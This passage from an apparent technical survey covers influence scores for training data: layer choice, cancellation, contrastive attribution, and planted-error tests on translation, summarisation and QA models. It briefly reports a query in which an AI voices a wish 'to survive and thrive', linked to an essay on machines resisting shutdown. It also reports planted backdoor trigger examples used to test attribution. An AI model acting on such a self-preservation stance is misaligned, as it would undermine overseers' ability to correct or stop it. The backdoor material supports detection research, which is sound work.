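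The columns can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the dot product for one component forecasts the effect of a training step that changes only that component's weights. For example, a step on the mismatched pair could lower the loss on the query through the output layer but have no effect through the source embeddings. The sum of the dot products for all components forecasts the effect of a full step. The published table reports cosines, which cannot be added this way without the gradient lengths, so it does not give the total.

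Which score works best also depends on what the user wants to find. If a customer complains that the model mistranslates a company's name, the useful training pairs have that name in the source, and a score that ignores the source will rank them too low. If the model instead produces a fluent English sentence unrelated to the German, a likely cause is a training pair that joins that sentence to the wrong source. A score computed from the output layer would find that pair, but one computed from the source embeddings might not.

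Lam and colleagues could have checked the forecast with little compute by starting from each of the five checkpoints, taking a single training step on the mismatched pair, and measuring the query's loss before and after. They report no such check for these pairs, so it is unknown whether 0.437 overstates the benefit.

Theory makes a clearer prediction for a pair with the right source and the wrong target, which should usually have a negative score. At the first target position, the model's input is the same for both pairs because they share a source and there are no target tokens yet. If the model gives "Volkswagen" a probability of 0.9 there and "In" (the first word of the malware sentence) 0.01, the error overlap is about −0.1, because raising the probability of "In" lowers that of "Volkswagen". At later positions the preceding target tokens differ and the conflict weakens, so the total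 should be small but below zero. All four published source-embedding scores for a replaced target are negative, but two of the four output-layer scores are slightly positive.

The value of −0.149 is large enough to be a strong signal. Moving the source embeddings along the edited pair's gradient would undo about 15% of what an equally long move along the query's own gradient would gain. The Volkswagen source has perhaps ten tokens with 512 weights each, and two random directions in a space of that size have an average cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude. Real gradients are far from random, so exceeding this level is a lenient standard, which even the average of 0.04 meets. The planted errors provide a tougher comparison, since the best-matching training pair for a faulty translation averaged only 0.06 to 0.10 by the source embeddings.

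The sign of a score also matters for cleaning data. When the query's translation is good, Lam and colleagues recommend removing the pairs with negative scores. A correct German sentence with a wrong English translation is the kind of pair that should be removed. In the published examples, the source embeddings would give such a pair a score well below zero. The output layer gives scores of −0.017 and 0.011, which would leave the pair in the middle of the ranking among thousands of irrelevant pairs.

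## Which layers the score should use, 2022 to 2025

Researchers usually compute influence scores from only part of a network because full gradients take a lot of computation. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimate that computing a gradient for every text in a pretraining corpus would take as much computation as the pretraining itself, which then cost millions of dollars. Accounting for curvature takes more computation still. When Yeh and colleagues timed several methods on a small text classifier, an influence function for one layer of 6,400 weights needed 3.52 seconds of preparation per training example, or about two days for all 50,000, compared with 0.003 seconds per example for TracIn on the last layer.

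Most researchers used the last layer because it is small and takes little compute. But the apparent effect of an edit also depends on the layer. After Lam and colleagues replaced the Volkswagen source, the pair scored 0.437 in the output layer and 0.006 in the source embeddings. Readers therefore need a reason to trust the layer before they interpret a change in its score.

### The cancellation effect

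Yeh and colleagues argue that for language classifiers the last layer is a poor choice. During training, some examples push a weight up and others push it down. If the pushes nearly balance, the weight hardly moves and cannot account for much of what the model learned, yet every example still receives a large score from it. They call this the cancellation effect and measure it, for a set of weights W, by the ratio

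C(W) = Σ_c Σᵢ η_c |∇_W L(zᵢ)| / Σ_c |W_{c+1} − W_c|

where c runs over checkpoints and i over training examples. The numerator adds up the lengths of all the gradients, and the denominator adds up how far the weights moved.

Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds whatever its input, illustrate the problem. In a small convolutional network that sorted news articles into four topics, the 102 biases had a slightly larger total gradient than the other weights but changed only about a sixth as much. To see whether this harmed the scores, Yeh and colleagues deleted the training examples ranked most helpful for a query, retrained the model, and measured how much its prediction for the correct class dropped. Leaving the biases out of the score nearly doubled the average drop, from 0.036 to 0.065.

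They then left out the biases and compared layers. A good score should give a negative number in the third column below and a positive one in the fourth.

| Layer of the news classifier | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples deleted | Harmful examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
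| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The embeddings did best and the later layers failed. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to "shared logic", meaning that late layers process different texts in similar ways, so the texts' gradients resemble one another. The average cosine between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the embeddings to 0.23 in the last layer. But four layers of one network are limited evidence for a relation between cancellation and quality. The score from all layers did about as well as the score from the embeddings alone, which also weakens the suggestion that including later layers makes the total score worse.

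The results were more striking on larger models. The next table gives the same two changes for BERT and its successor RoBERTa, with helpful examples first. The baseline in the middle column multiplies the TF-IDF similarity of the two texts by the dot product of the model's errors on them. TF-IDF is a word-matching formula related to BM25.

| Task and model | Last layer | Word matching times errors | Word embeddings |
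|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013, 0.023 | −0.067, 0.063 | −0.100, 0.149 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021, 0.028 | −0.090, 0.072 | −0.166, 0.130 |
| Sentence inference, BERT | 0.006, 0.026 | −0.004, 0.005 | −0.198, 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001, 0.003 | −0.001, 0.006 | −0.030, 0.033 |

On comments and news, simple word matching easily beat the last layer and did roughly half as well as the embeddings. It failed on sentence inference, where a single "not" can reverse the label, but the embeddings still worked, so the embedding score captures more than word overlap. The advantage on RoBERTa is about as large as the uncertainty Yeh and colleagues report for it.

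Part of the last layer's failure may come from the size of the model's error on each training example rather than from the layer's position. One training comment ranked among the twenty most helpful or the twenty most harmful for 39 of 40 queries. On average, 49 of the last layer's top 100 examples were also among the 100 training examples with the largest error, which does not depend on the query. Hanawa and colleagues had found the same problem with large gradients. Cosine similarity might have reduced it, but Yeh and colleagues used dot products throughout. In an edited pair, the edit could make the text harder for the model and so shift its last-layer score for almost every query.

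### TracIn-WE, word by word

Yeh and colleagues named their alternative TracIn-WE, for word embeddings. It is the sum over shared words from the previous section, added up over checkpoints, and it is cheap to compute even when the embedding matrix has millions of weights. A faster version keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each text. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the formula, but its worked examples follow the convention used here, with positive scores for helpful examples.)

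The score has a separate term for each shared word, which shows how much that word contributed. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, told someone "too lazy to fix tags" to "end it". Its score for a toxic query that called a reader "too lazy to remember anything" was −9.2, including −7.6 from "lazy". Its score for another toxic query, which mentioned the "lazy days of summer" and then urged suicide, was −3.45, including −3.12 from "end" and only −0.25 from "lazy".

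The breakdown divides up the score of the existing text, so it doesn't reliably predict how an edit would change the score. Replacing "lazy" in the training comment with a word found in neither query would remove the term of −7.6, but the score would not necessarily rise by 7.6. The gradient of every other word passes through the whole network, so it changes when "lazy" is replaced. Measuring the shift requires scoring the edited text.

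Yeh and colleagues made such edits and retrained the model. They took 40 comments that the model had misclassified with moderate confidence, used TracIn-WE to find the 200 most harmful training comments for each, and blanked out the most harmful word in each training comment. Retraining then corrected the mistake 70% of the time. The same procedure with a last-layer influence function corrected it 30% of the time, no better than retraining on unchanged data. Deleting the 50 most harmful comments entirely corrected it 73% of the time with TracIn-WE and 33% with the influence function. The experiment is good evidence that TracIn-WE can locate harmful material, but the two methods chose different comments as well as different words. Yeh and colleagues don't report a control that blanks a random word in the same comments, which would have isolated the effect of the word.

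Their other evidence on context comes from the word "not", whose term changed sign with the label in the previous section's examples. In one sentence pair, "not" was part of "not only … but", where it doesn't negate anything, and its term was close to zero (−0.05). The word's gradient had about the same length in all the pairs, so length does not explain the differences. Position might explain them, because "not" is in the first sentence of the "not only" pair but in the second sentence of the others.

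### Texts that share no words

Yeh and colleagues argue that TracIn-WE can detect influence between texts with different wording through the start and end symbols. They tested this on the toxic comments by considering only the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap with each query. Deleting the comments that TracIn-WE ranked as most helpful changed the prediction by −0.018, compared with −0.006 when the last layer was used for the ranking. When they removed the common tokens from the score, the effect disappeared (0.003). The start and end symbols alone gave −0.008, so punctuation and other frequent words also helped.

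These effects are small, and they appeared only when the embeddings were frozen. When the embeddings were trained with the rest of the model, no method found comments whose deletion changed the prediction in the expected direction, either because there was little influence to find or because every method missed it. Yeh and colleagues suspect that training moves the embeddings of similar words apart, so that what the model learns about one word no longer carries over to the other.

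A score computed from the gradients of frozen weights can only measure how similar two examples are, though that may still be useful. A dot product of gradients predicts the effect of a training step that changes those weights, and training never changes frozen weights.

### Lower, middle and upper layers of a large model

Grosse and colleagues could compare layers in a much larger model, with 52 billion parameters, because EK-FAC treats each layer separately and the total influence is the sum of the layers' contributions. They scored only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a Transformer's weights, so their "lower layers" do not include the embedding layer that Yeh and colleagues recommend.

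Influence was spread almost evenly across the network's layers when averaged over 50 queries and the 500 most influential texts for each. Individual queries differed, with influence concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation.

They then took the 10,000 highest-scoring texts for a query and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. One query completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". A text on retail inflation in India ranked first with the upper layers, and a report on American inflation in July 2018 ranked first with the lower layers. Both name the Consumer Price Index. The top text with the middle layers doesn't mention it and instead covers the trade deficit, personal income, consumer confidence and house prices. In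 another query, an AI system spoke of its wish "to survive and thrive". The top text with the upper layers was a management text containing the same phrase, while the top text with the middle layers was an essay on why a machine with a goal would resist being switched off.

If this pattern is general, an edit's effect on the score should depend heavily on which layers are used. Replacing "Consumer Price Index" with a paraphrase would lower the scores from the upper and lower layers sharply and the middle-layer score less. Grosse and colleagues did not test this. They describe the pattern as a tendency and print the top texts for two queries, but do not count shared tokens by layer. The candidate texts had also already scored highly with all layers combined, so the comparison may have missed texts that score highly only in the middle layers. Their experiments with reversed word order, described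 later, do edit the training text, but use the total score.

### The reply of 2025

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute both the cancellation effect and the recommendation based on it. They first object that the ratio treats a layer as one long vector, which hides what happens to individual weights. In the embeddings, a rare word's weights may receive a gradient from only one example, leaving nothing to cancel, while the gradients for a common word's weights cancel almost completely. The layer's low ratio mostly reflects the rare words.

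Vitel and Chhabra also prove that weights with high cancellation can improve a score. If a mislabelled example has a gradient of +1 for some weight and a correctly labelled one has −1, together they leave the weight unchanged, so the cancellation ratio is infinite. But for any query with a nonzero gradient at that weight, the two examples get opposite scores, which helps distinguish the mislabelled one. They prove only that a suitable query exists, and they acknowledge that such weights can also make the separation worse.

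They ran experiments on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language benchmarks that includes sentiment, paraphrase and inference. They flipped 20% of the labels in training sets of up to 4,500 examples, fine-tuned a model, and scored every training example against 500 validation examples. They then removed the 30% with the lowest scores, retrained, and measured accuracy on test data, repeating everything with ten random seeds. The embeddings did have the lowest cancellation, but across configurations the ratio hardly predicted accuracy after filtering. With averaged scores, the rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.2, and most were close to zero.

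The table below gives their TracIn results. Each number is the share of head-to-head comparisons, on the same task and seed, in which filtering with that layer's scores gave the higher accuracy.

| Weights used for TracIn | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-WE, top ten | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| All word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
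| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Despite the paper's title, the first layer beat the last one in all four models. The classification head also did badly with cosine scores (0.09 on Mistral), so large gradients cannot be the whole reason for its failure. TracIn-WE came first or close to first in three of the models. The results challenge the claim that embeddings are the best layer for every model and method. With cosine scores on Qwen, for example, the embeddings won 0.19 of comparisons and the two middle quarters won about 0.6.

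The best layers are only loosely "middle" ones. On Mistral they lie in the first half of the network, while on RoBERTa the last quarter was best for DataInf, an approximation of the influence function that takes less compute. Vitel and Chhabra also tested text generation, where a good score ranks training instructions of the same type as the query highest. The best results on this test generally came from layers 20 to 24 for both Qwen (28 layers) and Mistral (32 layers). The best depth evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

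The Llama results are a reason not to read too much into the comparisons. With averaged scores, no method beat removing 30% of the examples at random. Cosine scores later beat random removal, but only after Vitel and Chhabra changed how they combined the scores and picked two layers that were good at finding the flipped labels.

### Averages, ranks and votes

Each training example in these experiments has a separate score for every validation example and every layer, and these scores are usually averaged. Vitel and Chhabra propose two alternatives. Rank aggregation ranks the training examples by score for each validation example and layer, then adds up each training example's ranks. Vote aggregation gives k votes to the lowest-scoring training example for each validation example and layer, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero, then removes the training examples with the most votes. Both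 methods use only validation examples that the model classifies correctly.

On Mistral, TracIn worked much better with voting than with averaging. For film reviews, filtering with the classification head's scores gave a test accuracy of 74.1% with averaging and 90.3% with voting, compared with 80.8% for random removal and 93.8% for removing all the flipped labels. The head's scores therefore contained useful information that averaging had obscured. Voting also shrank the differences between layers. Across the layer groups, TracIn's win rates against all other combinations of method, layer and aggregation ranged from 0.27 to 0.59 with averaging and from 0.73 to 0.83 with voting. Much of the disagreement over layers is therefore about how to combine scores. However, voting made cosine scores worse on Mistral.

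On both Llama and Mistral, averaging TracIn over all layers gave nearly the same accuracy as using the head alone, within about one percentage point on every task. This repeats the dominance that Lam and colleagues saw in translation models, and presumably happened because the head's large values outweighed those of the other layers. Ranking within each layer before combining removes that imbalance.

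Ranks and votes may not reflect the effect of an edit. An edited pair's rank depends on the other training examples, so its score may fall a long way without changing its rank if no other example's score lies between the old and new values. With votes, an edit registers only if the pair is among the k lowest before or after the edit. Both schemes are better suited to filtering a dataset than to studying a single pair.

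### Flipped labels and edited segments

Flipping a label is itself an edit to one segment: the text stays and the target changes. It is tempting to conclude that the layers that find flipped labels are also the ones that respond best to a changed word. A short derivation from the standard loss shows why that does not follow. All eight tasks had two labels in these experiments. If a model gives the original label probability p, then flipping the label while the weights stay fixed multiplies the example's gradient by

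−p / (1 − p)

in every layer alike. At p = 0.9, the dot product with any query becomes −9 times what it was, and the cosine simply changes sign. The edit has the same relative effect in the embeddings, the middle layers and the head.

The differences between layers must therefore come from the unedited text. A layer does well at finding flipped labels if its gradients agree more between texts with the same correct answer than between texts with different answers. This makes it a reasonable candidate for deciding whether a whole training example belongs with a query, but does not show whether the score would respond to a changed date or name within the text. Vitel and Chhabra also average over hundreds of validation examples, while a test on an edited pair often has one query, so a layer that is reliable on average may still be erratic on a single query.

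A translation target, however, has many tokens and a vast number of possible replacements. Changing it does not multiply the gradient by a single number, and the effect can differ between layers, as it did for the Volkswagen pair.

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) addresses wording more directly. It rates the layers of LLaMA-2-7B by how strong their gradients are and how stable they stay across different surface forms. The rating peaked around layer 15, in the middle of the network, and fine-tuning on data selected with middle layers also gave strong results. This supports the idea that middle layers respond less to phrasing. But an edit test also needs a score that changes when a fact changes, and a score that barely changes under rewording might barely change then too.

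## Swapped months and countries as planted errors, 2022

The Volkswagen experiment shows how much a score changes when part of a pair changes, but nobody knows how much it should have changed. Lam and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a known answer. They put a wrong word into thousands of training targets, trained a new model on the corrupted data, and checked whether the scores could be used to trace the model's mistakes to the corrupted pairs. Unlike the Volkswagen edits, these pairs were in the training set, so they were a real cause of the mistakes.

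The test measures whether corrupted pairs rank above the other pairs in the training data. Nobody scored the corrupted pairs in their original form, so the test does not measure how much the corruption changed their scores.

### Four mistranslations

Lam and colleagues wanted to plant errors that a customer might report, so they chose months and countries. Whenever a training source contained one of four German words, they put the wrong English word into the target with 60% probability. The remaining pairs kept the correct word, so the model saw both translations. The queries were news test set sentences that contained the same German words, paired with the model's output.

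To save computation, they scored only the training pairs that contained the relevant words for each error in either language, plus some random pairs.

| Error | Pairs scored | Corrupted pairs | Queries | Precision of random picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August → January | 8,017 | 925 | 9 | 0.115 |
| Deutschland → Italy | 15,360 | 4,891 | 30 | 0.318 |
| Oktober → December | 11,927 | 2,422 | 8 | 0.203 |
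| Türkei → New Zealand | 14,963 | 7,417 | 22 | 0.496 |

Precision is the share of retrieved pairs that are corrupted. The last column divides the number of corrupted pairs by the number of pairs scored, and averages 0.283. This assumes the number of pairs scored includes the corrupted ones, which the paper does not specify. If that number excludes them, the average is 0.211.

A tougher baseline is 0.60. Lam and colleagues corrupted 60% of the pairs whose source contained "August", so picking pairs by that word alone would be right about 60% of the time. A score needs to beat 0.60 to show that it responds to the wrong translation as well as to the German word. Searching for "August" in the source and "January" in the target would find almost every corrupted pair without using the model, so the test is a check on the scores and doesn't show that anyone needs them for errors this simple.

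### Masking and subtracting, on one sentence

The corrupted model translated "Der Film läuft bei uns ab dem 25. August." as "The film will be filmed here on 25 January." The plain score uses the gradient of the whole output, so "film", "here" and "25" contribute to it along with "January". Lam and colleagues propose two ways to isolate the error, both of which need a better translation of the same sentence. This can be the human reference from the test set or a corrected output, in which someone has repaired only the error, giving "The film will be filmed here on 25 August."

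Masking multiplies the loss of each token by 0 or 1:

L_mask = − Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the reference is the guide, mₜ is 1 wherever the output differs from it. If a human translator had written "We are showing the film from 25 August", the mask would keep most of the model's sentence. If the corrected output is the guide, the mask keeps only "January". The query's gradient is then the gradient for predicting "January" after "The film will be filmed here on 25". The mask can also be applied to the corrected output to keep only "August". The corrupted pairs should then have the most negative scores, because training on them makes "August" less likely.

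The other method, gradient difference, keeps every token but subtracts one gradient from the other:

g = ∇L(x, output with "January") − ∇L(x, output with "August")

From "The" to "25", the two versions have the same source, the same preceding words and the same token to predict, so their terms cancel exactly. At the next position, the output-layer errors differ only in whether 1 is subtracted at "January" or "August". The predicted probabilities cancel, leaving +1 for "August" and −1 for "January". The full stop follows a different month in each version, but its terms nearly cancel if the model predicts it equally well after both.

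Leaving out the full stop, the output layer's dot product with a training pair z′ is

g · ∇L(z′) = Σᵤ (e′ᵤ(August) − e′ᵤ(January)) (h · h′ᵤ)

where h is the model's internal state just before the month, and e′ᵤ and h′ᵤ are the training pair's error and internal state at position u. Suppose the model has learned the proportions in the data, and gives "January" a probability of 0.6 and "August" 0.4 whenever the source contains "August". For a corrupted pair, the first bracket is then 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. For a correct pair it is −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2. For a pair that correctly translates "Januar" as "January" with a probability of 0.98, it is only about 0.02, and for a pair about films that mentions neither month it is close to zero. If the internal states before the month are similar, the corrupted pairs go to the top of the ranking and the correct "August" pairs to the bottom.

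This is contrastive influence, the score for one output minus the score for another that differs only in the detail of interest. Lam and colleagues subtract the gradients and then take the cosine. Subtracting the scores instead would give the same result with dot products but not with cosines, because each dot product would be divided by the length of its own query gradient before the subtraction.

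### How many corrupted pairs the scores found

The table gives the precision among the top 1% of the ranking, averaged over the four errors. For queries that contain only a correct translation, it uses the most negative scores.

| Query gradient | Source embeddings | Output layer | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.846 | 0.720 | 0.503 |
| Human reference | 0.876 | 0.794 | 0.481 |
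| Corrected output | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.531 |
| Output, masked using the reference | 0.893 | 0.840 | 0.654 |
| Output, wrong word only | 0.957 | 0.910 | 0.862 |
| Corrected output, right word only | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.924 |
| Output minus reference | 0.930 | 0.856 | 0.584 |
| Output minus corrected output | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.987 |

The plain full-model score beat random picking but did worse than picking every pair with the right German word. Subtracting the corrected output raised its precision from 0.503 to 0.987, and with the source embeddings, every retrieved pair was corrupted. The advantage held further down the ranking, with the full-model score's precision in the top 10% rising from 0.442 to 0.931.

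However, the top 1% contains far fewer pairs than were corrupted. For "August" it contains about 80 pairs, while 925 were corrupted, and for "Türkei" about 150, while 7,417 were corrupted. Even if every pair in the top 1% were a planted error, it would include only 2% to 9% of the planted errors.

The plain scores were much as the Volkswagen pairs would suggest. For the film sentence, the three pairs that scored highest in the output layer all translated "Januar" correctly as "January", so they matched the query's target but not its source. With the source embeddings, the top-ranked pair was a correct "Januar" sentence that shares "läuft" and "ab" with the query, and the next two were corrupted "August" pairs.

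The target embeddings did poorly with every kind of query, and their precision ranged from 0.303 to 0.474. A likely reason is that the wrong month enters them only when the model predicts what comes after it, which in the film sentence is a full stop.

The corrected output worked better than the output that contained the error, even without masking or subtraction. This is probably because every word in the model's own output had a high probability, so no single word dominates the gradient, while in the corrected output only "August" is improbable. If the model gives "January" a probability of 0.9 and "August" 0.05, the output-layer error vector at that position is more than ten times as long for "August" as for "January". A human reference also contains "August", but its different phrasing adds other improbable words that have nothing to do with the month.

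Subtraction helped less in a model that shared one matrix between the embeddings and the output layer. Precision rose only from 0.502 to 0.691 for the full model, and from 0.660 to 0.891 for the shared matrix alone. Lam and colleagues do not explain the difference. The averages cover only 69 queries, and the nine queries for "August" together count as much as the thirty for "Deutschland".

### Copied sentences, where the plain score did better

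Web data often contains pairs whose target is an untranslated copy of the source. Lam and colleagues added 176,004 such German-German pairs to the training data, which cut the model's BLEU score from 29.99 to 17.64. They took 40 test sentences that the model had copied instead of translating, and ranked the copied pairs together with 300,000 ordinary ones. Random selection would give a precision of 0.37. The precision in the top 10% was as follows.

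| Query gradient | Source embeddings | Encoder | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| Human reference | 0.525 | 0.452 | 0.548 |
| Output minus reference | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.949 |

Here the plain score worked best with every component. The full model gave the best results, although for the swapped words its plain score had done much worse than that of the source embeddings. Masking did not help because every token of the output was wrong.

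Subtraction fails here because the output is German and the reference is English, so they share hardly any words and almost nothing cancels. The model also assigns a high probability to a copy, which presumably gives the English reference a much higher loss and a longer gradient. The difference then consists mostly of the reference's gradient, which is poor at finding copied pairs.

Lam and colleagues conclude that copied sentences have similar gradients even when their words differ, so influence scores can find errors that a search for particular words would miss. The best evidence comes from the source embeddings, where precision was 0.930 even though all the sources are German and shared source words therefore cannot separate the copies from the translations. For the query "Golfer Langer erhält die Sportpyramide", the top pair was a copy of the single word "Binnenmarktanzeiger" (internal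 market scoreboard).

The full-model result is weaker evidence, because German words in the target could have revealed the copies. Common words such as "die" occur in many copied targets but in few English ones. A simple check for identical sources and targets would also have found the copies, but someone would first have had to suspect copying, whereas the influence score required only a faulty output.

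### Where to stop deleting

A company that wants to remove the responsible pairs has to decide how far down the ranking to go. Lam and colleagues could not find a rule for deciding this. A fixed score cutoff did not work because the highest score varied too much between queries. With gradient difference and the source embeddings, the highest score averaged 0.399 for "August" and 0.576 for "Deutschland". Even among queries about the same error, its standard deviation was between 19% and 36% of the mean.

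They also tried cutting each ranking at the largest gap between neighbouring scores. On average, this removed between one and just over three pairs per query, out of hundreds or thousands of corrupted ones. The scores fell steeply over the first few pairs and levelled off before the fiftieth, so the curve did not show where the corrupted pairs ended. Yet the pairs below that point were still mostly corrupted, as precision in the top 10% was 0.986 with gradient difference and the source embeddings.

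Choosing a fixed percentage works in an experiment where the number of planted errors is known. In a real corpus of perhaps billions of pairs, nobody knows how many pairs caused a given error. Lam and colleagues measured only retrieval and report no retraining without the pairs they found, so their results do not show whether deleting those pairs would have fixed the translations.

### Contrastive Error Attribution

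In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2023) apply the same idea to summaries and do retrain the model. They argue that making a correct text more probable does not necessarily make a particular wrong one less probable, because a generated text has countless alternatives. In a classifier with two labels, raising one label's probability always lowers the other's, so a contrast adds little.

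Their method replaces the product of gradients with actual training steps:

1. Collect a few faulty outputs of the same kind and have a person correct each one with as few changes as possible.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train one for a few steps on the corrected outputs and the other for the same number of steps on the faulty ones.
3. Compute the loss of every training example under both copies, and subtract the second loss from the first.

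A high score means that the model that learned the error fits an example better than the model that learned the correction. After a single small step, the two copies' weights differ by the step size times the gradient difference g, averaged over the collected errors. To first order, the score is therefore Lam and colleagues' contrast as a dot product. With more or larger steps, it also includes some of the nonlinear effects that a gradient product misses. It also takes less computation, because it requires only the losses for each training example, not a gradient.

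In a final stage, Ladhak and colleagues train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, and use it to rank the whole training set. This makes sense for cleaning data, but the classifier's output measures how much an example resembles those with extreme scores and is no longer an estimate of influence.

To test the method, they took news articles with one-sentence summaries. When a place name appeared in both the article and the summary, they swapped it in the summary half of the time. One corrupted summary has China instead of England reaching the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup. They fine-tuned BART, a language model for rewriting text, and used five faulty summaries per swap as queries. Corrupted examples made up about 1% of the data or less, a much smaller share than in the translation test. The table gives the area under the precision-recall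 curve, which averages precision over the whole ranking, so a method scores well only if it finds all the corrupted examples. Random ranking scores about 0.01.

| Swap | Corrupted examples | BM25 | TracIn | Contrastive Error Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England → China | 2,383 | 0.317 | 0.057 | 0.941 |
| Wales → Scotland | 1,881 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.903 |
| Australia → France | 722 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 0.917 |
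| London → Belfast | 1,234 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.964 |

Plain TracIn was barely better than chance and did worse than simple word matching on every swap. Most of the improvement came from the contrast. For London and Belfast, the full method scored 0.964, compared with 0.865 without the classifier and 0.177 without the contrast. Adding the contrast and the classifier to plain TracIn raised its score from 0.021 to 0.868, so the change to the training steps contributed the least of the three.

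The results did not depend on a single choice of checkpoint or number of corrected summaries. Without the classifier, the score for England and China was 0.857 at the best checkpoint and 0.769 at the worst. For Wales and Scotland, using ten corrected summaries instead of five raised the score from 0.686 to 0.723, and adding more did not raise it further.

Ladhak and colleagues then tested their method on errors that nobody had planted. In 18.05% of its summaries, a model trained on *New York Times* summaries named a person who did not appear in the article. Part of the cause was training summaries such as "Joanne Starkey reviews Villa Doria restaurant", where the article never mentions the reviewer's name. They used 20 corrected summaries as queries, deleted the 50,000 highest-ranked training examples and retrained the model. The rate fell to 5.24%, compared with 17.86% when TracIn chose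 the examples and 14.27% for the best of the other baselines. The new summaries overlapped slightly less with the human ones (ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, fell from 44.54 to 42.51).

For restaurant descriptions generated from structured data, five corrected examples were enough to cut the rate of factual errors from 6.08% to 2.76%, while TracIn cut it to 5.08%. These experiments show that the contrast can find examples whose removal fixes a real error, but they don't solve the threshold problem of how many to delete. For the newspaper, Ladhak and colleagues tried deleting two round numbers of examples, 20,000 and 50,000. For the restaurants, they deleted as many examples as a set of handwritten rules had flagged.

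### The need for a corrected output

Both methods depend on someone knowing what the model should have written. In the translation test, using an ordinary reference instead of a minimal correction lowered the full-model difference's precision from 0.987 to 0.584. Correcting five or twenty outputs takes little work when a customer has already pointed out the errors. It is harder when the user wants to trace an output to its source without knowing whether it is wrong, or when several corrections are equally good.

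Test sets of matched sentences avoid the problem because they come with the right answer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compute contrastive scores for grammar and facts, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does so for grammar. For freely written text, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing the alternative token, though someone still has to judge what counts as a better continuation. The procedure takes the highest-ranked token in the model's top ten that would plausibly lead to one. If there is none, it tries a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails too, a person chooses.

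In multiple-choice questions, the strongest competing answer can serve as the alternative. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions after planting wrong answers in some training examples and mismatched explanations in others. They found the wrong answers well with scores based on the answer token alone, which is a form of masking, or on its margin over the strongest competitor. These scores had areas under the precision-recall curve between 0.64 and 0.94, while scores based on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for the mismatched explanations. With a single-checkpoint gradient score, the area was 0.596 using the explanation's loss and 0.242 using the answer margin. Using a mask or contrast to score part of the output therefore finds errors in that part but can miss errors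 elsewhere.

The mask sometimes worked better than the contrast. Li and colleagues also planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. TracIn scored 0.872 at finding these examples using the answer token (the mask), 0.782 using the margin (the contrast) and 0.481 using the whole response.

When the target is only a word or two, the plain score may be enough, because there is little context to remove. In *DATE-LM*, a set of benchmarks for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to complete short factual statements. For selected entities, they consistently replaced half of the answers, for example Microsoft with Google. Depending on the model, the plain gradient cosine placed 49% to 63% of the relevant training examples in its top 50, compared with 24% to 31% for BM25. They then deleted ten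 top-ranked examples per entity and retrained. With the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the planted answer remained in 1% of the test cases when the deleted examples were selected using the gradient cosine, and in 27% when they were selected using BM25.

The comparison between the two methods is more informative than the size of the drop. Jiao and colleagues tested only statements for which the original model had given the planted answer in all five runs. Some of these answers might have changed after any retraining, and the results include no control with random examples deleted.

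Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also compare two trained copies of a model, but without using a corrected text. They train one copy towards a generated text and the other away from it, then rank the training examples by the absolute difference between their losses under the two copies. When they deleted the top-ranked passages and retrained small models on literary texts, the loss on four generated passages rose more than when they deleted the passages ranked highest by BM25 or the other methods they tried. This works for any output, but both copies use the same text, so the method can't separate the influence of a wrong month from that of the sentence around it. The absolute value also discards the sign, which in the translation test distinguished the pairs that taught "January" from those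 that taught "August".

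## Invented facts and reversed word order, 2023

Planted errors give a test a known answer, but they require training a new model on corrupted data, which takes too much compute when the model has tens of billions of parameters. Grosse and colleagues found a way to test edits with less compute on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They invented facts that no model could have encountered, wrote short texts about them, and computed the score that each text would have if it were added to the training data. The most compute-intensive part of an EK-FAC score, multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse curvature, does not involve the training text, so they could do it once per query and then score each new version of a text by computing one gradient.

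### Six groups of edits

The idea came from a query about a real fact, "The first President of the United States was George Washington", in which only the name counted towards the loss. The highest-scoring training texts contained the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", and the phrase consistently came before the name. With the larger models, this held even though the wording varied widely. But a ranking of existing texts cannot show that order matters, since texts in the opposite order may be rarer or differ in other ways.

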